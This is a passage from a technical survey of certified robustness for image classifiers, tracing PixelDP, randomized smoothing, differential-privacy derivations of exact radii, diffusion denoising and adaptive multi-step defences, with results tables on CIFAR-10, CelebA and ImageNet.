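Many pairs of ε and δ describe the same Gaussian noise. Under each pair, an event with probability q at x has probability at most e^ε · q + δ at x + v, which is a straight line in q. The exact limit is the curve Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + ‖v‖/σ) from the half-space argument. Each line touches the curve at one value of q and lies above it everywhere else. PixelDP uses one line for both A and the runner-up, whatever their probabilities.

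With two classes, one line is enough if we apply it to "not A" and choose it well. Take ε = ‖v‖²/(2σ²). In Balle and Wang's exact condition, the first term is then Φ(0) = ½, and

δ = ½ − e^ε · Φ(−‖v‖/σ).

The prediction survives if the probability of "not A" stays below one half, that is, if e^ε · (1 − p_A) + δ < ½. Substituting δ cancels both the ½ and the factor e^ε and leaves 1 − p_A < Φ(−‖v‖/σ), or

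‖v‖ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

This is the exact radius, and it comes from ordinary (ε, δ)-differential privacy. In the running example, the right pair at the edge of the ball is ε = 0.354 and δ = 0.215.

We can now separate the two repairs. The radii are again multiples of σ, for two classes and the best admissible ε:

| Noise formula | Event in the inequality | p_A = 0.8 | p_A = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | A | 0.24 | 0.55 |
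| Textbook | Not A | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Exact | A | 0.77 | 1.32 |
| Exact | Not A | 0.84 | 2.33 |

At p_A = 0.8, the noise formula accounts for nearly all of the loss, so changing the event adds little. At 0.99, neither repair recovers much of the loss without the other. With more than two classes, "not A" and the runner-up generally have different probabilities, so each needs its own line and one pair is no longer enough.

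### From PixelDP to randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter credit Lecuyer and colleagues with proposing the smoothed classifier as a provable defence and with training the first certifiably robust ImageNet classifier. They also cite two earlier groups that had used similar noise without proving any guarantees. In a footnote on the first page, they write that smoothing first appeared under the name "PixelDP", with DP for differential privacy, and that they chose a different name because their improved analysis does not involve differential privacy.

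That accurately described their proof, though it was easy to misread as a limit of differential privacy itself. The two-class derivation above shows that privacy theory can also give tight certificates.

The names now cover slightly different things. Yan and colleagues describe randomized smoothing as the special case of PixelDP's construction with Gaussian noise on the input, for which a tighter certificate is available. The exact radius is not confined to the special case, however. If Gaussian noise follows a layer with sensitivity Δ, an attack of size L shifts the features by at most ΔL, and the half-space argument applies to the features as it does to pixels. The certified radius for the image is then

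R = σ/(2Δ) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

A PixelDP network with Gaussian noise can therefore have its certificates recomputed from stored vote counts, without retraining and without a single new run.

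## Certified accuracy in experiments, from PixelDP to current smoothing

A certificate's practical value depends on how confident real networks remain under noise. Lecuyer and colleagues tested PixelDP on five public image datasets. They trained up to four networks on each, with Gaussian noise calibrated to ε = 1 and δ = 0.05 against 2-norm attacks of size L. The ImageNet version puts the noisy autoencoder in front of a pre-trained Inception-v3 network, and the others add the noise after their first convolution.

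The noise had the following effect on ordinary accuracy, in percent:

| Collection | Network | No defence | L = 0.03 | L = 0.1 | L = 0.3 | L = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | Inception-v3 | 77.5 | – | 68.3 | 57.7 | 37.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures, 100 classes) | ResNet | 78.6 | 73.4 | 62.4 | 44.3 | 22.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures, 10 classes) | ResNet | 95.5 | 93.3 | 87.0 | 70.9 | 44.3 |
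| SVHN (house numbers) | ResNet | 96.3 | 96.1 | 93.1 | 79.6 | 28.2 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Small convolutional network | 99.2 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 98.2 | 11 |

(The paper's text disagrees with this table in two places. It gives 37.7% for CIFAR-10 at L = 1.0, which is the ImageNet figure, and it swaps the losses at L = 0.1, which are 9.2 points on ImageNet and 8.5 on CIFAR-10.)

The ImageNet network with L = 0.1 had a certified accuracy of 59% at radius 0.09. An attack of that size can change one colour value by 23 levels on the 0 to 255 brightness scale, or a hundred values by about 2 levels each. The network with L = 0.3, which used more noise, had a certified accuracy of 40% at radius 0.2.

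More noise lowers certified accuracy at small radii and raises it at large ones. On CIFAR-10, the network with L = 0.03 did best up to a radius of 0.03, the one with L = 0.1 from there to 0.14, and the one with L = 0.3 beyond that. The second crossover probably comes more from the formula than from the networks. PixelDP's Gaussian radius cannot exceed 0.57σ, which is 0.145 for L = 0.1, so that network's certified accuracy must fall to zero there.

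For 1-norm attacks on CIFAR-10, Laplace noise worked better than Gaussian noise at L = 0.1, certifying 73% of images at radius 0.19 compared with 65.4%. At L = 0.3, Gaussian noise was consistently about 1.5 points ahead.

### PixelDP under attack

Lecuyer and colleagues also attacked 1,000 random test images per model with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients to search for a small change that flips the label. Noise makes these gradients fluctuate, so an attack can fail even when adversarial examples exist. To prevent this, they averaged the gradient over 20 draws of noise at every step. They checked that the attack beat random perturbations and that accuracy fell to zero for large enough attacks.

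On ImageNet, attacks of size 0.5 reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 11%, while the PixelDP network with L = 0.1 stayed above 60%. At size 1.5, accuracy was 0% for the undefended network, 30% for PixelDP with L = 0.1, and more than 39% with L = 0.3.

These attacks are far larger than any radius PixelDP could certify, at least partly because its proof was loose. With the noise of the L = 0.1 network, an image classified correctly in 98% of runs has an exact radius of 0.5.

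PixelDP's main rival without a certificate was adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images. On CIFAR-10, the best-known adversarially trained model, from Aleksander Madry's group, had 87.3% accuracy on unattacked images, compared with 87.0% for PixelDP with L = 0.1. Under 2-norm attacks of size up to about 1.2, PixelDP was as accurate as that model or slightly more accurate. The 2-norm comparison favours PixelDP, because Madry's group had trained their model against ∞-norm attacks, under which it did better than PixelDP.

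A certificate also lets an application act only on predictions whose certified radius meets a chosen threshold and refer the rest to a person. With a threshold of 0.05, PixelDP kept more than 60% of the CIFAR-10 images and classified 93.9% of those correctly. Under attack, these predictions were up to 10 percentage points more accurate than the Madry model's. Some of this advantage comes from PixelDP being able to skip hard images, while the Madry model had to classify every image.

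Lecuyer and colleagues also compared PixelDP with a certified defence by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, which trains a network to minimize a provable bound on its worst-case error. On SVHN, PixelDP was more accurate both without an attack (93.1% against 79.6%) and under 2-norm attacks of size 0.5 (55% against 17%). Wong and Kolter's method could not yet handle a ResNet, so their network had only two convolutional layers and one small dense layer. They too had trained against ∞-norm attacks. The result therefore shows the benefit of being able to use large networks more than it shows which proof is tighter.

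### The 2019 results

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter added the noise to the pixels and used the exact radius. Their base classifiers were a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet and a 110-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10, both trained on noisy images. With the best of three noise levels at each radius, they obtained these results on 500 ImageNet images:

| Radius | Noise σ | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same classifier |
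|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 19% | 44% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

(Their summary table lists σ = 0.50 for radius 2.0, which must be a slip. With 100,000 runs, that noise level cannot certify a radius above 1.91, and their detailed table gives σ = 1.00.)

An attack of size 1.0 can change one colour value from black to full brightness, or a thousand values by 8 levels each. An attack of size 3.0 can change nine values from black to full brightness.

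The CIFAR-10 results show the same trade-off. At σ = 0.12, ordinary accuracy was 83% and certified accuracy was 60% at radius 0.25, but no image had a certificate at radius 0.5. At σ = 1.00, ordinary accuracy fell to 47%, but certified accuracy was 14% at radius 1.5.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter also ran a fairer comparison with a later version of Wong and Kolter's method, using 2-norm certificates and the same small ResNet for both. Smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii. With a 110-layer network, which the other method could not handle, smoothing certified more at every radius. They attribute the small-network result to the other method's training procedure, which tends to push many weights to zero. The other method's guarantee is deterministic, whereas smoothing's can fail with a small probability.

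### How much came from the better bound

The headline figures, 59% at radius 0.09 in 2018 and 49% at radius 0.5 in 2019, come from different networks with noise in different places, so the difference between them does not measure how much the proof improved. To isolate the proof's effect, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter applied PixelDP's bound, the Rényi bound of Li and colleagues, and their own bound to the same ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25.

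Their published accuracies and the three formulas are enough to calculate the main differences. An image has an exact radius of 0.5 at this noise level if its top class has a probability of at least 97.7%, so 49% of the images were classified correctly with at least that probability. All three radii grow with the probability, which means that each bound reaches 49% certified accuracy on the same images, only at a different radius:

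| | PixelDP's bound | Rényi bound | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius with 49% certified accuracy | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Largest radius possible with 100,000 runs | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

For the same network and votes, the exact bound nearly quadruples the radius at which the classifier reaches 49% certified accuracy. At radius 0.5, PixelDP's bound would certify no images.

Nearly all of the apparent progress between the 2018 and 2019 papers seems to come from the proof rather than the network. When the top class has a probability of about 88%, PixelDP's bound gives a radius of 0.09, while the exact radius is 0.30. The 2019 classifier's certified accuracy under the exact bound was 67% at radius 0 and 49% at 0.5, so at 0.30 it was between those values. It would therefore have scored in the same range at radius 0.09 under PixelDP's bound, where the 2018 network scored 59%. The networks'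 ordinary accuracies were also similar, at 67% and 68.3%, with nearly the same σ. The comparison is rough because the two papers also used different image sizes and estimated their averages differently.

The improvement was smaller for Laplace noise, where PixelDP's bound had been less loose. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* lists 1-norm results on CIFAR-10 for PixelDP's bound and for a tighter one that Teng and colleagues published in 2020. At radius 0.5, certified accuracy was 55.7% with PixelDP's bound and 60.4% with the tighter one. For networks trained without noise, the figures were 10.6% and 12.8%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

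### Training the base classifier

Because the Gaussian radius was already exact, most later progress has come from base classifiers whose predictions are more consistent under noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter trained theirs on images with random noise added. They found that the training noise should match the noise at prediction time, and that too little training noise does more harm than too much.

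Four later methods change what the network learns from those noisy images:

- SmoothAdv (2019) trains the base classifier on adversarial examples that attack the smoothed classifier.
- MACER (2020) makes the certified radius itself part of the training objective.
- Consistency regularization (2020) penalizes a network for giving different predictions on different noisy copies of the same image.
- SmoothMix (2021) trains on blends of a clean image and an adversarial version of it.

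*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* collects published CIFAR-10 results for these methods. Each row of the table uses the best network for each radius, so it can combine several noise levels:

| Training method | Certified at 0.25 | at 0.5 | at 0.75 | at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise only | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| SmoothAdv | 74.9% | 63.4% | 51.9% | 39.6% |
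| MACER | 71.0% | 59.0% | 46.0% | 38.0% |
| Consistency regularization | 68.8% | 58.1% | 48.5% | 37.8% |
| SmoothMix | 67.9% | 57.9% | 47.7% | 37.2% |

All four methods add at least 14 points at radius 0.5 under the same certificate. SmoothAdv leads at every radius, but the numbers come from separate papers, so small differences between the methods may not mean much.

### Removing the noise first

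These training methods require a new classifier for smoothing. Denoised smoothing, which Hadi Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead puts a denoiser D in front of an existing classifier f and smooths the combination f(D(x + noise)). The proof of the certificate still applies because the denoiser and the classifier together form a base classifier.

The denoiser can learn to reproduce the clean image, or to produce an image that the classifier labels the same way as the clean one. Salman and colleagues got better results with the second objective. Even so, their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 41% at radius 0.5, slightly below the 43% from training the classifier on images with random noise added.

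Diffusion models provided much stronger denoisers. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise step by step. In training, it sees mixtures of a clean image x and standard Gaussian noise z,

x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · z,

where a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t increases. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2022 that an off-the-shelf diffusion model can serve as D. Their method has three steps:

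1. Find the step t at which √((1 − a_t)/a_t) is closest to σ. For σ = 0.5 on the model's own pixel scale, this is where a_t = 0.8.
2. Multiply the noisy image by √a_t, which turns it into the kind of mixture the model saw in training.
3. Let the model estimate the noise once, subtract the estimate, and classify the result.

A diffusion model normally removes noise over many steps, but here a single step is faster and avoids accumulating errors.

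The classifier matters as much as the denoiser. With the same CIFAR-10 diffusion model, an unmodified 110-layer ResNet reached 45.2% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* reports 57.0% for a vision transformer with 87 million parameters, also without smoothing-specific training.

The denoised image still differs from the original. If the model estimates the noise as ẑ, its output is x + σ(z − ẑ), so any error in the estimate is multiplied by σ. The result may be a sharp picture of the wrong thing, and a classifier trained on clean photographs has not been trained to detect such errors. Carlini and colleagues reduced the problem by fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images.

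*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* goes further and fine-tunes the classifier on harder cases. For each training image, the method starts from random noise, changes it in the direction that most increases the classifier's error after denoising, and trains on the result. One change per image was enough in most experiments.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

On ImageNet, this last method achieved the highest certified accuracies in its paper's comparison. The 2019 results are shown alongside for reference, and each row again uses the best noise level at each radius:

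| Base classifier | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on random noise (2019) | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 15% | 12% |
| Diffusion denoiser, unchanged classifier | 62% | 54% | 40% | 30% | 23% | 13% |
| Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned classifier | 68% | 59% | 49% | 39% | 32% | 22% |
| The same, fine-tuned on the hardest noise (2025) | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 38% | 29% |

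Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 has risen from 49% to 74% under the 2019 formula. But the last three rows come from only 100 images, so the 74% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 65% to 82%, and the six-image lead over ordinary fine-tuning could partly be luck. Such small samples are common because certification is slow.

The same method certified 62.8% of 500 CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5, 54.6% at 0.75 and 46.6% at 1.0. SmoothAdv did slightly better at 0.5, with 63.4%, and clearly better at 0.25. Denoising seems to help most at larger radii.

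All these tables use the noise level that turned out best for each radius, but a deployed classifier has to commit to one. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* lets the noise level depend on the image. One smoothed classifier chooses σ from a short list, and a second classifies the image with that σ. An attacker who could change the choice of σ would invalidate the second certificate, so the method certifies both steps and reports the smaller radius. The paper's proofs were also checked by computer in the proof language Lean.

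On ImageNet, with σ chosen from 0.5 and 1.0, the dual method reached 60.6% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and 48.0% at 1.0, compared with 55.8% and 41.0% for an earlier method with variable noise. An unmodified classifier with a fixed σ of 0.5 did better than both, with 64.4% and 52.4%, and stayed ahead up to radius 1.5. It could certify nothing at 2.0, where the dual method reached 17.0%. In this test, variable noise let one system cover a wider range of radii, but with somewhat lower accuracy at the smaller ones.

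*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports much higher figures, including 84.3% on CIFAR-10 at a 1-norm radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at 3.0. These are not comparable with the others because the method treats the network as locally linear instead of counting votes.

Smoothing also has competition again at ImageNet scale, from networks that limit how fast their outputs can change. These networks had long done poorly on large image collections, but *LipNeXt* (2026) scales them to billions of parameters and improves on earlier ones by 8% at radius 1 and by 3% at radius 36/255 (about 0.14).

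### Accuracy lost on clean images

Every smoothed classifier in these experiments loses some accuracy on clean (unattacked) images. The best 2025 ImageNet models classified 79% of clean images correctly at the lower noise level and 68% at the higher one, which they needed to certify radii of 2.0 and above. The 79% is higher than the 77.5% for PixelDP's undefended Inception network, but undefended networks have also improved.

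Shpilevskiy and colleagues measure this more directly, because they started with a classifier whose accuracy on clean ImageNet images was known to be 88.6%. They smoothed it with several diffusion-based methods, including adaptive ones, and tested it on 250 images. Clean accuracy fell to about 70% at σ = 1.0, 55–60% at σ = 1.5, and 45–48% at σ = 2.0. The amount of noise affected accuracy far more than the choice of method.

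These figures count every image for which the correct class gets the most votes. Certified accuracy at radius 0 is lower, because CERTIFY abstains unless it can show that the class has a probability above one half. With Carlini and colleagues' method at σ = 2.0, the most frequent class was correct on 46.8% of images, but only 26.8% received a certificate of any size.

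## Recovering the exact radius from differential privacy, and certifying defences with several steps

The half-space proof covers a classifier that reads the image once, adds noise and processes the result. It doesn't cover a defence that looks at a noisy image, decides which part matters and then reads the image again, because the second reading depends on the outcome of the first. Privacy researchers often deal with this kind of dependence, since an analyst usually chooses the next question after seeing the last answer. We can use their composition rules here without losing any certified radius, but only if we use a form of differential privacy that describes Gaussian noise exactly.

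### Privacy as a limit on hypothesis tests

Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, define privacy through a guessing problem. An observer sees one output of a mechanism and must guess whether the input was x or its neighbour x′. Guessing x′ when the input was x is a false alarm, and guessing x when it was x′ is a missed detection. An observer who always guesses x never raises a false alarm but misses every x′.

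For each false alarm rate α, the trade-off function T gives the lowest rate of missed detections that any test can achieve. A mechanism M is f-differentially private if, for all neighbours x and x′ and every α from 0 to 1,

T(M(x), M(x′))(α) ≥ f(α).

A higher f means more privacy. The highest possible f is f(α) = 1 − α, which holds when the output does not depend on the input. In that case, an observer who accepts a false alarm rate of 5% misses 95% of the cases.

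Gaussian noise makes two images at distance r exactly as hard to tell apart as two normal variables with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and μ = r/σ. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test is a threshold. If we put it at Φ⁻¹(1 − α), the variable with mean 0 exceeds it with probability α, and the variable with mean μ stays below it with probability

G_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ).

A mechanism whose trade-off functions never fall below this curve satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy. An observer who accepts 5% false alarms misses 87% of cases at μ = 0.5, 74% at μ = 1 and 9% at μ = 3. Dong and colleagues consider 0.5 reasonably private, 1 borderline and 3 basically not private. For comparison, an image with p_A = 0.99 keeps its label up to μ = 2.33.

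### One curve for all pairs of ε and δ

Ordinary differential privacy fits into the same picture. A mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private exactly when its trade-off functions never fall below

f_{ε,δ}(α) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε · α, e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − α)},

which consists of straight lines. For Gaussian noise, Balle and Wang's exact condition, with μ in place of Δ/σ, gives the smallest valid δ for each ε. Dong and colleagues prove that μ-Gaussian differential privacy is equivalent to all of these pairs together. G_μ is therefore the upper envelope of their lines: at every α, the highest line reaches the curve.

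Take the running example, with p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.2, and an attack at the edge of the exact radius, where μ = 0.842. At a false alarm rate of 0.2, three of the pairs give these bounds:

| ε | Smallest δ | Missed detections, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.326 | 0.474 |
| 0.354 | 0.215 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.075 | 0.381 |

The curve itself gives 0.500. The middle pair produced the exact two-class radius earlier. A different pair would be best at another false alarm rate, so keeping the whole curve avoids having to choose a pair.

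### The exact radius from the curve

Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, turn any such curve into a certificate by using the predicted label as a test. Suppose the observer answers "attacked" whenever the label is not A. On the original image, this answer is a false alarm, which has probability 1 − p_A. On the attacked image, the observer misses the attack whenever the label is A, so the probability of A on that image is at least f(1 − p_A).

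Now suppose the observer answers "attacked" whenever the label is the runner-up B. The false alarm rate is p_B, the rate of missed detections is at least f(p_B), and B's probability after the attack is therefore at most 1 − f(p_B). Class A keeps its lead if

f(1 − p_A) > 1 − f(p_B).

This holds for any noise and any norm, provided f is a valid curve for all attacks of the size in question. For Gaussian noise on the pixels, f is G_μ with μ = r/σ. The two sides then equal the worst-case probabilities from the half-space proof, Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ), so the condition gives the same exact radius:

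r < σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The privacy version also applies to graded scores, because a test can return "attacked" with any probability between 0 and 1. PixelDP's average scores can therefore replace p_A and p_B in the formula.

### One definition for robustness and privacy

Pinot, Yger and colleagues (2019) had already compared the definitions of privacy and robustness in *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples*. They call a randomized classifier robust if, for all but a share γ of inputs from the data distribution, no perturbation up to a given size changes the output distribution by more than a given Rényi divergence. When γ = 0, this is Rényi differential privacy with nearby images as neighbours, except on a set of inputs with total probability zero.

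The definitions differ when γ is positive, because a robust classifier may then fail on a few inputs, while a private mechanism must protect every record, including the most unusual one. Adding Gaussian noise to the pixels does not use this allowance, because the divergence between two noisy images depends only on the distance between the originals, not on where they lie in the input space.

A small divergence also doesn't guarantee a stable label. If class A leads class B by 51% to 49%, a tiny change in the output distribution can reverse the order, even though the mechanism is just as private as it is on an image where A wins every run. A certificate therefore needs the image's class probabilities as well as the privacy guarantee. Pinot and colleagues also suggest that privacy researchers could adapt the tools for testing robustness to check whether a mechanism is as private as its designers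 believe.

### Several noisy readings of one image

The privacy proof becomes useful when a defence reads the image more than once. If one mechanism is μ₁-private in the Gaussian sense and a later one is μ₂-private, then the two outputs together satisfy the guarantee with

μ² = μ₁² + μ₂².

The later mechanism may depend on the earlier output. An attack shifts the first reading by up to μ₁ standard deviations and the second by up to μ₂. The two noises are independent, so they act like perpendicular directions, and the squares of μ₁ and μ₂ add as in Pythagoras' theorem.

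Lyu and colleagues apply this to k readings with noise levels σ₁ to σ_k. An attack of size r has μ = r/σᵢ at step i. The whole defence therefore has the same guarantee as a single reading whose σ satisfies

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + … + 1/σ_k²,

and its certified radius follows from the usual formula with this σ.

To match the guarantee of ordinary smoothing with σ = 0.5, we have a budget of 1/σ² = 4. A first reading with σ₁ = 0.7 uses 1/0.49 = 2.04 of it, and the remaining 1.96 allows a second reading with σ₂ ≈ 0.71. For an attack of size 0.25, the two steps have μ₁ = 0.357 and μ₂ = 0.350. The total is √(0.1276 + 0.1224) = 0.5, the same as for one reading with σ = 0.5, so the radius in the running example is still 0.42. If we had to add the μ values directly, the total would be 0.707 and the radius only 0.30.

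Composition matters here because the classifier sees both readings within a single run. It did not matter across the thousands of runs in CERTIFY, because those runs only estimate a fixed average. So for a defence with two readings per run and 50,000 runs per image, composition covers two readings, not 100,000.

In this accounting, letting the second step depend on the first does not weaken the guarantee. If both steps read the whole image, we could average the two readings, with weights of 0.51 and 0.49, and get one reading with σ = 0.5, so splitting the budget does not improve the defence by itself. The defence improves only if it uses the first reading to make the second more informative, and it may not use the clean image in any other way while doing so.

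### Masking irrelevant pixels

Lyu and colleagues found such a use against ∞-norm attacks, which may change every number in the image by up to r. For an image of d numbers, such a change can have a 2-norm of √d · r, so the standard certificate divides the Gaussian radius by √d. In each run, their defence works as follows:

1. It adds noise with standard deviation σ₁ to the image, and a small network turns the noisy image into a mask w, with a weight between 0 and 1 for every pixel.
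2. It multiplies the original image by the mask and adds fresh noise with standard deviation σ₂ · ‖w‖₂/√d.
3. It averages the two noisy images pixel by pixel, with weights that minimize the remaining noise, and classifies the result.

The second step can use less noise because an attacker who changes each number by at most r can move the masked image by at most ‖w‖₂ · r in the 2-norm. The mask shrinks the attack and the noise by the same factor, so their ratio, μ₂ = √d · r/σ₂, doesn't depend on the mask, and we can fix it in advance as the composition rule requires.

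Suppose the relevant object occupies 32 by 32 pixels of a 96 by 96 image. A perfect mask keeps one ninth of the pixels, so the noise in the second step falls to a third, from 0.71 to 0.24 in the example above. Averaging this second reading with the first leaves noise of about 0.23 on the object, compared with 0.5 under ordinary smoothing with the same guarantee.

The factor √d stays in the formula for the radius. Masking helps by improving the class probabilities, because the classifier sees a clearer object and is right in more runs. It brings no such benefit against 2-norm attacks, since the attacker could concentrate the whole change on the pixels the mask keeps.

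### Results on CIFAR-10, CelebA and ImageNet

To test the idea where it should help most, Lyu and colleagues placed CIFAR-10 pictures at random positions along the edges of larger, irrelevant background photographs. They compared the adaptive mask with ordinary smoothing, with a mask that is the same for all images, and with UniCR, a method that learns the shape of the noise distribution during training. With σ = 1.0, certified accuracy at radius 0 was as follows, in percent:

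| Image width | Ordinary smoothing | Fixed mask | UniCR | Adaptive mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (no background) | 48.0 | 47.3 | 46.1 | 49.3 |
| 48 | 42.5 | 45.1 | 44.3 | 47.6 |
| 64 | 41.3 | 40.0 | 42.2 | 50.4 |
| 96 | 33.8 | 36.9 | 41.3 | 56.3 |

(The paper gives two different figures for the adaptive mask at σ = 0.5 and width 64, 69.9% and 65.4%. The other methods score between 45% and 64% there.)

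The adaptive mask does better on larger images because it can discard more. With a perfect mask, the noise on the picture falls from 1.0 at width 32 to about 0.45 at width 96. The rise from 49.3% to 56.3% comes with a weaker guarantee, because the same class probabilities certify an ∞-norm radius only a third as large at width 96 as at width 32. The fair comparison is therefore across each row, where all methods use the same radius formula.

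These figures come from 200 test images and three training runs. On all 10,000 test images of standard CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.25, the adaptive mask reached 77.7%. Ordinary smoothing reached 73.7% with its original training settings and 77.2% with a better-tuned optimizer, so most of the apparent improvement came from the optimizer rather than the mask.

The CelebA experiment is closer to a real task. The network sees a photograph of a face, cropped at random to 160 by 160 pixels, and must decide whether the mouth is slightly open. The mouth can be almost anywhere, so a fixed mask has to keep nearly everything, whereas the adaptive mask learned to find the area around the mouth. Certified accuracy rose sharply:

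| σ | ∞-norm radius | Ordinary smoothing | Adaptive mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.002 | 68.3% | 84.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 45.0% | 79.3% |
| 1.0 | 0.008 | 21.3% | 49.3% |

A radius of 0.004 is about one level on the 0 to 255 brightness scale, so even the improved guarantees cover only very small changes to each pixel.

On unmodified ImageNet photographs, the gains nearly disappear. At σ = 0.5, certified accuracy at radius 0.001 rose from 48.9% to 50.5%, and at σ = 1.0 it rose from 21.7% to 23.1% at radius 0.005. At σ = 0.25 and radius 0, the jointly trained system was slightly worse than ordinary smoothing (65.7% against 66.5%). The gains are probably small because the useful evidence in these photographs is spread over much of the image, so the mask can remove little. The defence also takes about twice as long, 26 seconds instead of 12 for a CIFAR-10 image.

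### Guided diffusion with a privacy filter

Lyu and colleagues fix every μ in advance. Shpilevskiy and colleagues extended the method to a diffusion model, where this is impossible. Their defence starts from pure noise and builds up an image in 20 denoising steps. At each step, the diffusion model predicts a clean image x̂ from the current noisy one, and the defence pulls this prediction towards the real input x:

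(1 − s) · x̂ + s · x,

where s sets the strength of the guidance. It then mixes the result with the current noisy image and adds fresh noise. The input enters only through the term s · x, so the fresh noise has to hide only changes in that term.

With a_t as in the earlier description of diffusion models, the prediction has the weight

c_t = √a_{t−1} · (1 − a_t/a_{t−1}) / (1 − a_t)

in the next image. If an attack changes pixel i by rᵢ and the fresh noise there has standard deviation σ_{t,i}, the step has μ = s · c_t · rᵢ/σ_{t,i}. The diffusion model chooses σ_{t,i} itself, by looking at the current noisy image. The cost of a step is therefore random and depends on everything that happened before.

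A privacy filter handles steps whose privacy parameters depend on earlier outputs. It sets a total budget in advance, computes each step's parameter just before the step runs, and blocks any step that would exceed the budget. Smith and Thakurta (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition for Gaussian Differential Privacy*, proved that a filter for Gaussian privacy only has to keep the sum of the steps' squared parameters from exceeding μ². The whole sequence is then μ-private, even when the parameters depend on earlier outputs. A group led by Antti Koskela proved the same result independently.

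The proof shows how to produce the entire sequence from a single noisy reading W. Let W be normal with standard deviation 1 and mean 0 or 1, depending on which of two neighbouring inputs was used, and let V be independent normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the first step has μ₁ = 0.6, then 0.6W + 0.8V has the right distribution for its output. Once the input is fixed, 0.8W − 0.6V is independent of that output and can serve as the output of a second step with μ₂ = 0.8. If μ₂ is only 0.5, we scale 0.8W − 0.6V down and add noise. We don't need to know μ₂ when we release the first output, and since every output comes from W by post-processing, the sequence reveals no more about the input than W does.

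Shpilevskiy and colleagues run such a filter for every pixel, with a budget of 1/σ². If each guided step used 0.08, the budget would allow twelve guided steps at σ = 1 but only three at σ = 2. When the budget runs out, the guidance stops, and the diffusion model finishes the image without using the input again. Combining the pixels gives μ = r/σ for a whole attack of size r in the 2-norm, so the certified radius is the same as for ordinary smoothing with noise σ.

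(The published algorithm sets the starting budget to 1/σ, although the proof needs 1/σ². This is probably a slip in the text. If the experiments used 1/σ too, the run labelled σ = 2.0 would have had only the protection of σ = 1.41.)

Shpilevskiy and colleagues tested 250 ImageNet images, and the benefit of guidance was small. Certified accuracy at radius 0 was, in percent:

| Method | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
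|---|---|---|---|
| One-step denoising | 62.0 | 38.4 | 26.8 |
| DensePure, one vote | 57.6 | 40.0 | 25.6 |
| DensePure, five votes | 61.6 | 45.6 | 31.2 |
| Guided, one vote | 58.8 | 40.8 | 27.6 |
| Guided, five votes | 60.4 | 46.8 | 32.0 |
| Guided, then one final estimate | 61.2 | 44.8 | 31.2 |

DensePure adds the noise once, removes it in several steps and can take a majority vote over several denoised versions. At σ = 1.5, guidance with five votes certified 21 more images than one-step denoising. DensePure with five votes came within three images of the guided method's total, so most of the gain seems to come from repeated denoising and voting. At σ = 1.0, one-step denoising did best.

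The version in the last row, which replaces the remaining denoising steps with one direct estimate of the clean image, had the highest accuracy without a certificate at every noise level. At σ = 1.5 it reached 60.0%, against 55.2% for one-step denoising. Shpilevskiy and colleagues explain that every unguided step adds randomness that doesn't help robustness. Voting reduces this randomness, but on difficult images it can also turn a narrow lead for the right class into a majority for a wrong one. Guidance mixes the model's predictions with the input, which makes the picture more detailed but may change what it shows, for example by turning a blurred dog into a sharp cat.

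### Limits of the accounting, and uses in 2026

The filter does not extend to every kind of noise. The obvious generalization combines the trade-off curves of all steps so far and stops before the result falls below a chosen curve. Tran, Koskela and colleagues (2026), in *f-Differential Privacy Filters*, prove that this can fail. This can happen when the curves of two possible next steps cross, so that each step is weaker than the other at some false alarm rates. Choosing between them after seeing an earlier output can combine both weaknesses and exceed the budget, even though either choice on its own would have stayed within it.

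The simple sum of squares is safe because Gaussian curves with different μ never cross. Pure differential privacy also has a simple filter, which adds up the ε values (*Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, 2026). A guided defence against 1-norm attacks could therefore use Laplace noise with this filter. For other noise, a designer can still fix all the curves in advance and combine them numerically.

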